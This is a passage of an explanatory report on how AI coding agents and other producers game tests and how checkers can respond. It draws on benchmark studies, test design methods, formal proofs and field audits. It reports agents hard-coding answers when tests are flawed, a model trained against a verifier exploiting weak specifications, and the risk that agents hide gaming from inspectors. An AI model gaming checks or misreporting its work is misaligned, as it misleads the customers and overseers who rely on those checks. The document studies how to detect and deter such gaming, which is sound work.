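EvilGenie also included nine problems with tests that rejected some correct answers. Some of these tests accepted only one of several correct answers, and others contained a mistake. Agents stored answers far more often on these problems.

| Agent | Stored answers, 145 sound problems | Stored answers, 9 flawed problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 0.7% | 44% |
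| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 2.1% | 33% |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0% | 22% |

With only nine problems, 44% is four programs and 22% is two, so we can learn little from the differences between agents. But all three agents stored answers more often when the tests were flawed, which fits the earlier finding that agents tend to cheat when honest work won't pass.

It can be hard to say whether a producer is gaming a flawed test or working around it. In one EvilGenie problem, the tests required an arbitrary number of decimal places that varied by case. One program calculated the right answers, then looked up how many decimal places each test required. Gabor and colleagues didn't count this as gaming. They also point out that many of the passes in ImpossibleBench came from correcting a faulty test. The agents were told not to do that, but a customer might welcome the correction.

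SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of coding agents, shows how such flaws can affect a hidden test. It asks agents to fix 500 real bugs without seeing the tests. In 2024, experienced engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, three to a problem, to remove those with bad tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

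In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests called a function by the name "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so a working program that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the task description didn't ask for. For example, one description mentioned a single fault, but the tests also covered two others that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.

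The flawed problems total about 82 of the 500. If honest work could never pass them, an honest agent could score at most about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Some of the flawed problems may have been very difficult rather than impossible, so the limit could be higher. It could also be lower, because OpenAI examined only the problems that o3 struggled with and may have missed other flawed ones.

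An agent can pass a test that checks for unstated details if it already knows them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required an option called "edit_only", which wasn't in the description. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the option from a later version of the software. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, which they must have seen in training. A higher score could therefore mean that a model remembered more of the answers. OpenAI stopped reporting its results on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

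These flaws may also explain some of the drop in agents' honest success when Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, because the bug-fixing tasks in ImpossibleBench came from SWE-bench Verified. An agent that could read the tests would have known to name its function "get_annotation". How much hiding a test lowers honest success therefore depends partly on how well the task description covers what the test requires.

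Newer benchmarks can have the same fault. According to the forum post *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, the tests for one ProgramBench task cover two commands that the documentation available to the agent doesn't mention.

### When to announce what the test covers

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), the economist Lazear examined the value of secrecy by comparing an exam to police watching for speeding drivers. The police can watch only part of the road, just as an exam can cover only part of a subject, and they have to decide whether to announce where they will be.

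Suppose the police watch a share *p* of the road, the fine is *F*, and speeding along any mile is worth *V* to a driver who cares only about the average outcome. If the police keep their positions secret, the driver expects to pay *pF* for each mile of speeding, and so will obey the limit everywhere if *pF* is greater than *V* and nowhere if it is smaller. If the police announce their positions, the driver will obey the limit only where they are watching, as long as *F* is greater than *V*. Secrecy therefore works better when *pF* is greater than *V*. When it is smaller, announcing the positions at least slows drivers on the watched part of the road.

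The same reasoning applies to pupils. If learning is easy for them, keeping the exam questions secret can get them to study the whole subject. Pupils who find learning very hard may give up when anything could be on the exam, so Lazear concludes that they should know exactly what it will cover. They will then study only the tested part, which is better than studying nothing.

Suppose the bookkeeper's firm handles 20 kinds of order and she will test five of them. Handling each kind takes the programmer 60 euros' worth of work, and for each kind that fails the test, she deducts 150 euros from the programmer's fee. Suppose also that the programmer thinks only about money. If she announces the five kinds, the programmer will handle only those. If she keeps them secret, each kind has a 25% chance of being tested, so skipping one costs the programmer 37.50 euros on average. That is less than the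 60 euros of work, so the programmer will handle none. If she raises the deduction to 300 euros, skipping a kind costs 75 euros on average, and the programmer will handle all 20. Testing ten kinds at the original deduction would have the same effect.

Real programmers won't behave so mechanically, because some kinds of order are easier to handle than others and many programmers want the program to work. But the example shows that secrecy can backfire when a test covers little of the work and the producer loses little by failing it. The example also assumes that the programmer can't guess which kinds the tester will choose, but the judges in Wen and colleagues' experiment mostly chose predictable tests.

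*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) studies secrecy about rewards. In its model, a producer has two tasks, and only the producer knows which takes less effort. A producer who knows the rewards in advance can concentrate on the easier task, but one who is unsure which task will earn more takes a risk by neglecting either.

Suppose the bookkeeper will toss a coin and pay a bonus of up to 1,000 euros for the quality of either the invoices or the credit notes. A programmer who works only on invoices will get 1,000 euros or nothing, while one who divides the effort equally will get about 500 however the coin lands. The two choices pay the same on average, but a programmer who dislikes risk will prefer to divide the effort, even if credit notes take somewhat more work.

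The scheme costs more because people who dislike risk usually want higher pay for accepting it. Ederer and colleagues show that secrecy is still the better choice in some settings, and can remove the checker's disadvantage from not knowing which task is easier. Secrecy works less well on a producer who cares only about the average payment, since that producer will still choose the easier task. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a high average score, so uncertain rewards may do less to balance an AI agent's effort than a cautious person's. Lazear's argument doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

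### What the bookkeeper can do alone

The bookkeeper can give the programmer one example of each kind of order, with the correct total, and say that the hidden orders in the final check will combine these kinds. The examples show what she wants, and the hidden orders test whether the program can do more than reproduce the example totals.

She should recalculate any totals herself before giving them out, so that a clerk's old mistake doesn't force an honest programmer to choose between the right answer and the accepted one. She should also write down any rule the totals depend on, such as whether the discount comes before tax, and invite the programmer to tell her if an example looks wrong. If she uses a coding agent, she can tell it to stop and ask her when an example looks wrong. GPT-5 and o3 gamed far fewer tests when given this kind of option.

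For the hidden check, she can invent orders that the firm never received, so that their totals aren't in any file. Suppose six things can complicate an order:

- reduced-rate goods
- a customer discount
- a delivery charge
- a foreign address
- a deposit already paid
- a returned item

The six complications make 15 pairs. If each hidden order combines three complications, six well-chosen orders are enough to cover every pair. Working out the six totals by hand might take her an hour and requires no programming skill. Ten orders picked at random from last year's files might include none of these pairs.

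She should keep the hidden orders and their totals on paper or on a computer the producer can't reach, especially if the producer is a coding agent, which may be able to read every file on the machine it works on. She should run the orders herself and compare the totals with her own. If the program fails, she can name the rule it broke without giving the correct total. She can then write new orders for the next attempt, because each result she reports reveals something about the old ones.

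She could also give the code and her description of the job to a second AI model and ask whether the program treats particular orders specially. Suppose 10% of the programs that pass her check are gamed, and the second model flags half of those and 2% of the rest. A flagged program has about a 74% chance of being gamed, so she would have good reason to have an expert review it. If the model doesn't flag a program, the chance falls only from 10% to about 5%.

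Her hidden orders can test only the complications she thinks of. She might still catch a rounding mistake by luck, if one of her six orders has prices for which rounding each line gives a different total from rounding the sum.

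## Checks that cover more cases: general rules and machine-checked proofs

To test cases she hasn't thought of, the bookkeeper could state a rule that every correct invoice obeys, such as that the total equals the pre-tax sum plus the tax, and have a computer run the program on thousands of invented orders. Programmers call this property-based testing. According to *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026), it requires a rule (the property), a generator that produces valid inputs, and a way to tell from the output whether the program obeyed the rule.

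If a fault affects one order in a thousand, ten random orders have a 1% chance of including an affected one, and 5,000 have a 99% chance. The extra orders take almost no effort, and the bookkeeper doesn't have to work out their totals. But if the generator never produces a credit note, the check can't find faults that affect only credit notes. Valid inputs can also be hard to produce. In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) needed valid inputs for 3,910 small programs. Drawing inputs at random and discarding the invalid ones produced nothing usable for 478 of the programs. Building the programs' requirements into the generator cut that number to 139.

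AI systems can write such tests too. Naziri and colleagues ran two AI test writers on ten large programs, including databases and compilers, and filed 180 bug reports. Other people had already reported 44 of the bugs, and maintainers have confirmed 65 of the rest. Earlier models did worse. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which the rules that models wrote were often false, or so trivial that almost any program would satisfy them.

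### Two orders that must agree

A rule can also connect two runs of a program. Metamorphic testing changes an input and checks that the output changes as it should. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) traces the method to a 1998 proposal by Chen and colleagues. It helps when nobody knows the right output. Saha (2020) points out in *Improving The Effectiveness of Automatically Generated Test Suites Using Metamorphic Testing* that it is usually easier to predict how two outputs are related than to predict either output.

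An order for three chairs at 40 euros each and two lamps at 25 euros each comes to 170 euros before tax and 204 with 20% tax. If the bookkeeper lists the lamps first, the total must still be 204. If she doubles every quantity, the pre-tax sum must be 340.

Suppose the programmer stored the results of the ten old orders under their order numbers, so all ten totals match. Reordering the lines doesn't expose the trick, because the order number stays the same, but doubling the quantities does, because the program still prints 170.

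The table compares this program with three others. The bookkeeper applies both rules to the ten old orders, none of which includes reduced-rate goods.

| Program | Ten old totals | Reordering lines | Doubling quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Stores the ten results | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Always prints 0 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Charges the standard tax rate on everything | Pass | Pass | Pass |

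It matters that she starts from orders with known totals, because a program that stores the results for some orders might print 0 for all others. On invented orders, it would satisfy both rules, since reordering the lines leaves 0 unchanged and twice 0 is 0.

The program with the wrong tax rate passes everything. Both rules compare the program's outputs with each other, so they can't expose a mistake that the program makes consistently. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) warns that a program can obey all the chosen relations and still be faulty. To catch the wrong rate, the bookkeeper needs a rule about the tax itself, for example that an order of only reduced-rate goods carries 10% tax.

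Rules can also cause false fails. If the firm gives 10% off orders of five chairs or more, three chairs cost 120 euros and six cost 216, so a correct program will break the doubling rule.

On the other hand, a rule can expose a fault the bookkeeper has never heard of. Her rule might be that splitting a line for six items into two lines of three doesn't change the total. If each item costs 1.01 euros, the 20% tax on a single line of 6.06 euros rounds to 1.21. If the program rounds the tax on each line, the tax on two lines of 3.03 euros is 0.61 each, or 1.22 in total. She would see the one-cent difference and could ask which figure the firm's rules require.

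She can tell the programmer about these rules in advance, because nobody can store answers for an unlimited supply of new orders. A fixed set of cases lacks this protection, even if the task calls for a general rule. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes models that passed the check on such reasoning tasks by using shortcuts for individual cases.

### Planting errors to test the tests

Mutation testing measures how well the bookkeeper's tests catch errors. Software makes many copies of the program, plants one small error in each, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and runs the tests on every copy. The mutation score is the share of copies that fail. If her ten invoices catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the score is 60%. They might miss a copy that charges 11% instead of 10% on reduced-rate goods, because none of the invoices includes such goods. Without reading any code, she can see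 from the score that her tests are weak, though she may need help to see what the missed errors have in common.

The score is an imperfect measure of how good the tests are. If the programmer forgot reduced rates altogether, there is no code for them in which to plant an error, so the tests can score 100% without checking those rates. Some planted changes also make no difference to the output, so even perfect tests can't catch them.

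Silva and colleagues judged written requirements instead of tests, checking whether each set allowed only one output for each input. They used mutation scores only for the 324 programs that their better methods couldn't settle, so the score may do better on ordinary cases. Of the 72 sets that allowed only one output for each input, 61 scored below 100%. Of the 252 that didn't, 21 scored 100%.

A producer can also game the mutation score. Meta uses mutation scores to guide an AI system that writes tests, according to the survey mentioned above. A system rewarded only for the score could run the current program on many orders and record its output as the right answers. Those tests would catch almost any change to how the program handles those orders, but they would accept all the mistakes it already makes. The mutation score measures how tightly the tests constrain a program's behavior, so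 someone still has to judge whether that behavior is right.

### Stronger tests for AI-written code

The extended HumanEval tests that Stroebl and colleagues used came from EvalPlus, a 2023 project. Researchers have since added tests for the real bugs in SWE-bench too. *UTBoost* (2025) used newly generated tests to find 36 tasks whose original tests were inadequate. Some of these tasks appear in both collections below. *UTBoost* then reran the AI-written fixes that had passed those 36 tasks.

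| Collection | Tasks with inadequate tests | Fixes that had passed | Fixes that the new tests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | 23 | 599 | 170 (28%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 26 | 584 | 92 (16%) |

These percentages cover only the tasks with inadequate tests, so the share of rejected fixes across a whole collection would be much smaller. Most of the fixes passed the stronger tests, but some may still be wrong in ways neither set of tests covers.

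*Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from Django, a toolkit for building websites. A bug report concerned "escape", a function that makes special characters safe to display. The original tests checked only the output of "escape", so they accepted a fix that corrected it but left out a change this required in "urlize", a function that turns web addresses into links. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) describes the opposite problem, in which a fix changes too much. Faulty additional changes accounted for 36.4% of the fixes it judged certainly wrong.

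*SWE-ABS* (2026) applies mutation testing to whole fixes. It generates plausible wrong fixes that pass the existing tests, then writes new tests to reject them. The new tests must still accept correct fixes that differ from the original programmer's. Otherwise they would only replace false passes with false fails, as when SWE-bench tests required a function name that wasn't in the task description.

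### When a computer checks every step

A proof can cover every case, whereas a generator tests only a sample, however many orders it produces. For example, reordering the lines of any invoice leaves the pre-tax sum unchanged, because numbers add up to the same sum in any order. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers usually do the checking because there are so many steps.

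Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. If the kernel is sound, meaning that it never accepts a proof of a false statement, no number of attempts will get a false theorem past it. More attempts did help against the bookkeeper's check, which 64% of incapable programmers passed within twenty tries.

In July 2026, Lean's kernel turned out to be unsound. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and the kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces this to a missing check, which made it possible to prove a contradiction, from which anything follows. A week-old copy of nanoda, an independent proof checker, also accepted the false proof, because of an unrelated bug that its developers had already fixed. The Lean team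 had a fix an hour after the bug report. An AI system specialized in cybersecurity then helped them find other bugs in the kernel, all of which nanoda caught.

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now comes with four additional proof checkers. One of them, con-leche, has a proof that it can't accept a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is consistent. A bug in the software that translates con-leche into machine instructions could still cause an error, so there is a second version in another programming language. Breitner, who supervised con-leche's development, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026. Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit one in Lean without being asked to.

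### Checking what a proof proves

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean code, far more than anyone could read in a day, yet the Lean community certified it the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons for accepting it:

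- the formal statement of the hypothesis is correct
- the code compiles
- the code proves exactly that statement
- several independent proof checkers accept the proof

Two of the four concern the statement, because a proof checker can't verify that a formal statement means what people think it means. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. The statement therefore existed before the proof, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it. After Alpöge's release, the community copied the statement into a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem in the proof.

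A producer could also leave the statement unchanged but alter the definitions it relies on. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) ruled this out by showing that all 8,322 Mathlib files were identical to the official ones. The proof also assumed nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

Other formal proofs need more work of this kind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how easily a statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Written in Lean with the usual symbol for natural numbers, the statement is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This slip is fairly harmless because nobody can prove the false version, but a slip that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous.

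The classification of finite simple groups was recently formalized, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Xena reports no known claim that anyone has carefully checked all of them, and describes the existence of the proof as the best evidence that they are right. This is reasonable if the definitions were fixed first, because a wrong one would probably have made the theorem false. The proof is weaker evidence if the producer could adjust the definitions until it succeeded.

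A formal proof may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026, OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematical results. In about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. Readers can check this without understanding the proof, but they need to read Lean and know the mathematics well enough to compare the statement in the code with the one in the paper.

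The written argument also needs checking. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof. The Lean proof establishes the theorem but doesn't show that every step of the written argument is right.

### Programs that meet an empty requirement

Programmers can prove things about software in the same way. In Dafny, a language designed for this, they write a specification of what must be true of a program's input and output. A verifier then tries to prove that the program always meets the specification. If the bookkeeper's specification requires only that the total is never negative, a program that always prints 0 meets it for every possible order.

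Silva and colleagues found many specifications of this kind. One program was supposed to calculate how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long, but its specification required only that the answer not be negative. A program that always answers 0 therefore passed verification, even though the right answer for a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1 is 462.

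They call a specification weak if it allows more than one output for some valid input, and strong if it always allows exactly one. By this definition, 3,323 (85%) of the 3,910 specifications they examined were weak. To show that a specification is weak, they produce a second program that also passes verification, and an input for which the two programs give different answers. An AI system had labeled the larger of their two collections, and 252 of the 359 specifications it labeled "strong" were weak, counting only files with a single program. People had labeled the smaller collection, and 19 of its 185 "strong" specifications were weak.

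The 85% figure comes from benchmark exercises, so it may not hold for industrial software. A weak specification isn't always a mistake, since some tasks have several acceptable answers. A strong specification can also be wrong. For example, "Add 20% tax to every order" allows only one total per order, but that total is wrong for reduced-rate goods.

Large verified systems have had the same problem. Silva and colleagues cite an earlier study of IronFleet, a verified system that runs across several computers. IronFleet carried out each request only once, even if it arrived twice, but its specification didn't require this. Researchers disabled the protection with a small change, and the system still passed verification.

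Training a model against a verifier can make it exploit weak specifications. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a small model that earned 1 point for a program that passed verification, 0.1 for one that only compiled, and nothing if it changed the specification or switched the verifier off. Its average reward on unfamiliar tasks rose from 0.02 to 0.54. But an inspection of some of its programs showed that it had learned to return 0 when the specification required only a non-negative answer. In other tasks, the specification contained a function that computed the answer, and the model called it. Those programs were correct, but they didn't show that the model could write the function itself.

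An AI model then screened a larger set of tasks for specifications that were unfaithful or revealed too much. In a new training run on the remaining tasks, the average reward peaked at 0.25 and ended at 0.10. The screening also removed easy tasks, so weak specifications may explain only part of the drop.

A producer that writes its own specification can pass verification even more easily, by writing one that requires nothing. *SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write specifications, gave empty specifications a score of zero because one that passed verification could otherwise outscore a meaningful one that failed.

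### Rules that take bookkeeping but no programming

*Bug or not Bug?* says that choosing metamorphic relations takes a deep understanding of both the program and its subject. The bookkeeper understands only the subject, but that is enough to come up with many useful rules.

| Rule | What she has to know |
|---|---|
| Listing the goods in another order doesn't change the total | What an invoice is |
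| Doubling every quantity doubles the pre-tax sum | Whether the firm gives quantity discounts |
| A credit note for a whole invoice cancels it exactly | Bookkeeping |
| An order of only reduced-rate goods carries 10% tax | Tax law |
| Sending the same order twice produces one invoice | That software may resend a message after a lost connection |

A short list like this isn't unusual. Testers typically use five to nine relations, according to *Metamorphic Relation Prioritization for Effective Regression Testing* (2021).

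Turning the rules into working tests does take programming, so she would need a person or an AI system to do it, preferably not the producer. The translation can introduce errors. In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) had AI models separately translate a programming task's description and its tests into Lean, then tried to prove that no program could satisfy both. This can reveal an impossible task before an agent tries to cheat on it. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the method produced proofs for 51% of the tasks the researchers had deliberately made impossible. But people examined 60 of the proofs, all of which Lean had accepted, and found that only 52 were faithful to the original task and tests.

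The bookkeeper can look for bad translations without reading them. She can describe an error in plain words, such as charging the standard rate on books, ask for a copy of the program with that error, and see whether the tests reject it. If she has a formal specification, she can use her old invoices to help check it, because Dafny's verifier can confirm that a particular order comes to 412.60 only if the specification implies that total. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) reports that ordinary test cases used in this way are effective at revealing incomplete specifications.

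She could also ask for two different invoices that the specification allows for the same order, like the ladder answers of 462 and 0. If one is absurd, she knows the specification is too weak, just as TiCoder's users could reject a wrong answer the tool proposed.

The last rule in the table is the hardest for her to come up with. She knows that a customer shouldn't get two invoices for one order, but she may not know that a program can receive the same order twice.

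## Random inspection by experts and payment on later results

A programmer would probably think of the duplicate order. The bookkeeper could hire one to read every program she accepts, but she would then pay for skilled work twice. Reading a random sample costs much less. Suppose the members of her trade association accept 1,000 small programs a year from the same coding agent, each after a check like hers, and share the cost of an expert who reads some of them.

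### How many programs to inspect

If gamed programs make up a share *g* of those accepted, and the expert inspects *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one gamed program is

1 − (1 − *g*)^*n*.

With *g* = 5% and *n* = 45, the chance is about 90%. The total number of programs hardly matters as long as it is large. Inspecting 45 is about as informative for 100,000 programs as for 1,000, so a little expert inspection can support many outcome checks.

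The formula assumes that the expert recognizes all gaming on sight. If the expert recognizes only half of it, *g*/2 replaces *g*.

| Share of programs gamed | Gaming the expert recognizes | Chance of finding any in 45 inspections | Inspections needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | All | 90% | 45 |
| 5% | Half | 68% | 91 |
| 1% | All | 36% | 230 |
| 1% | Half | 20% | 460 |

The rows for "half" also assume that the expert misses cases at random. If the expert always spots stored totals but never notices an altered test, more inspections will not catch the altered tests. A second expert with different experience would then help more than a larger sample.

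Inspecting a sample leaves most of the gamed programs in use. If 50 of the 1,000 programs are gamed, 45 random inspections will find about two of them. The association learns that some programs are gamed, but it still has to find the other 48 or so.

### When gaming stops paying

The prospect of an inspection can also discourage gaming. As with Lazear's speeding drivers, a producer who cares only about money will do honest work if the probability of an inspection times the penalty exceeds the gain from gaming. Suppose storing the totals saves a programmer 300 euros' worth of work, and the association inspects one program in ten. The penalty then has to exceed 3,000 euros, or 6,000 if the expert recognizes gaming only half the time. If the fee was 2,000 euros, demanding a refund isn't enough, and the association would have to inspect more programs or threaten a larger loss, such as the end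 of all future orders.

A penalty is harder to define for an AI agent. The agent has no money to lose, and a customer's complaint doesn't change the model unless its developer acts on it. During training, the penalty can be a low score. Suppose a pass earns 1 point, gaming always passes, and honest work on a hard task passes 10% of the time. Gaming then earns 0.9 points more than honest work on average, so if experts inspect 1% of attempts, the penalty has to exceed 90 points to deter it. Even then, the agent might learn to hide its gaming from the experts.

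After training, the penalty has to fall on the supplier, for example as refunds, lost orders or the cost of inspecting everything else the agent has delivered. One bookkeeper's refund won't persuade a company to retrain a model, but complaints from 1,000 customers who share their findings might. Retraining could improve the agent for every customer.

AI judges could inspect every program cheaply, and they did well in EvilGenie. But their verdicts also become less reliable once developers train producers against them.

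### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested the threat of audits in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A national program gave a typical village about $8,800, and an elected team bought the materials and hired the workers. Team members could steal by reporting more rock than they had bought, or by charging the project for work that villagers had done for free.

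Government auditors normally examined about 4% of these projects. In 283 villages chosen by lottery, officials learned before construction began that auditors would certainly come and would read their findings aloud at a village meeting. The researchers used a separate lottery to test monitoring by villagers. In some villages, they handed out 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings where the project team accounted for its spending, because Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend without one. In others, they added an anonymous comment form to each invitation.

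Olken couldn't tell from the village accounts how much was missing, so he sent engineers to the finished roads. They dug ten holes, each 40 centimeters square, at random points in each road and measured the sand, rock and gravel. They estimated how much material each road contained from these samples and the road's length and width. Surveyors asked suppliers and buyers in nearby villages about prices, and the workers about their pay. Some sand always blows off the truck or stays behind in the hole, so the researchers also built four 60-meter test roads from measured quantities of material to see how much the engineers would fail to find. The villagers didn't know about the survey until the engineers arrived, so they couldn't prepare.

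On average, about 24% of the reported spending was missing. The table shows the approximate share missing without and with each measure.

| Measure | Main road costs | Materials | Unskilled labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain audit | 27.7% → 19.2% | 24.0% → 16.2% | 31.2% → 23.1% |
| Invitations | 25.2% → 23.0% | 20.9% → 22.1% | 36.9% → 18.0% |
| Invitations and comment forms | 25.2% → 22.8% | 20.9% → 18.0% | 36.9% → 26.7% |

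The fall from 27.7% to 19.2% is only marginally significant (*p* = 0.058). The evidence is stronger when the comparison includes culverts and other small works built with the roads (*p* = 0.034). The engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits, and the effect was no different in villages that auditors had already visited during construction. The threat of an audit therefore seems to have mattered more than any corrections the auditors made.

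A fifth of the money was still missing when an audit was certain, because the expected penalty was small. Auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly procedural. In 38% of the villages the team hadn't followed the rules for choosing suppliers, and in 17% receipts were missing. A missing receipt is suspicious but doesn't prove theft, and village officials were rarely prosecuted. The expected penalty was larger for village heads who faced an election within two years, and Olken estimates that audits cut the missing share in their villages to about 6%.

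Some of the corruption may have moved to hiring, which the auditors didn't check. In villages facing an audit, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to work on the road for pay. The average for all households was 30%. Olken thinks hiring relatives was probably another way of profiting from the project, but can't rule out that they were more reliable workers.

The audits were still worth the money. Each cost about $366, including the villagers' time, and reduced the missing money by about $468. Olken suggests that auditing a quarter or half of the villages might be better value, since it could achieve most of the benefit at a fraction of the cost.

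### What the villagers could and couldn't see

The invitations raised attendance at the meetings by about 40% but had little effect on the total amount missing. They roughly halved the missing wages but did not reduce losses on materials, which made up more than two thirds of the cost.

Olken (2009), in *Corruption Perceptions vs. Corruption Reality*, compared the engineers' estimates of the missing money with the suspicions of 3,691 villagers. The villagers knew a little, but when the missing amount was 10% higher, the share who suspected corruption was only about 0.8% higher. They noticed when the team had inflated prices but not quantities. Most villagers know what a load of gravel costs, whereas even an engineer has to measure carefully to tell how much of it is in a road. Reported prices were on average no higher than market prices, and nearly all of the missing money was taken by inflating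 quantities, possibly because the officials deliberately hid their theft where villagers couldn't detect it.

But lack of skill doesn't explain everything. The villagers' suspicions didn't correlate with missing wages either, yet the invitations reduced the amount missing. Olken's explanation is that workers who came to the meetings could fight for their own pay, while a thin layer of gravel harmed everyone only a little, so nobody had much reason to complain. Consistent with this, the invitations reduced missing wages less where more of the workers came from other villages and couldn't attend.

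The comment forms reduced the missing money only when schools distributed them. Neighborhood heads, who were part of the village government, seem to have given them mostly to people who liked the project. The forms they handed out came back with better ratings, although more money was missing in those villages.

The bookkeeper's customers are a little like the road workers. They have good reason to check for overcharges, so she will probably hear about invoices that are too high, but she can't rely on them to report invoices that are too low.

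Ten holes were enough to judge a road because missing rock makes the whole road thinner. In a program, by contrast, a table of stored totals may sit in one file out of 200, and an expert who reads ten files at random has a 5% chance of opening it. Random sampling therefore works well for choosing which programs to inspect, but within a program the expert should go straight to the code that calculates the totals.

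### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit. The required measurements would have cost a typical textile factory around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking them.

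In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. The researchers assigned each of these factories an auditor by lottery and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how well their readings matched the engineers'.

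Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the reported readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Auditors apparently wrote down readings that would pass without attracting attention.

The table covers all the air and water pollutants in the comparison.

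| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors reported as within the limit | 84% | 67% |
| Repeat readings within the limit | 56% | 62% |
| Largest possible share of "within the limit" reports that were true | 66% | 92% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditing firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules. The improvement therefore came from the incentives rather than from the participation of more honest firms.

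Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this pay had an effect of its own. The changes probably depend on each other. For example, if factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with some repeat measurements.

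Factories under the new rules reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with nearly all of the reduction coming from the dirtiest factories. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit. Honest audits made detection more likely for every factory, but only the worst polluters were likely to face such action. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers who repeat the measurements might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

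If the bookkeeper's programmer offers to have a colleague certify the code, the bookkeeper should decline and choose the reviewer herself. She should pay the reviewer the same fee whatever the verdict, and enough to cover a proper reading. The trade association could also have a second expert repeat some of the reviews.

### Expert review of code that passed its tests

An expert reviewing code has no layer of gravel to measure, so the verdict depends more on judgement. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. Most of these fixes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier. They did not know who or what had written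 each fix.

They accepted only 68% of the human fixes. Even after allowing for this, METR found that they would have turned down about half of the AI fixes that had passed the tests. Some of these didn't solve the reported problem or broke something else, so the tests had given a false pass. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Code like this will make the bookkeeper's program harder to edit when the tax rules change, even if she doesn't care about style today.

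In an earlier comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), agents attempted 18 real tasks from two large projects. Their code often worked but couldn't be used as it stood, because it lacked tests, was badly formatted or was of poor general quality. This looks more like neglect of qualities that weren't checked than like gaming.

The newest model in the 2026 comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better. The agents also had only one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after a reviewer's comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults and doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the models can do.

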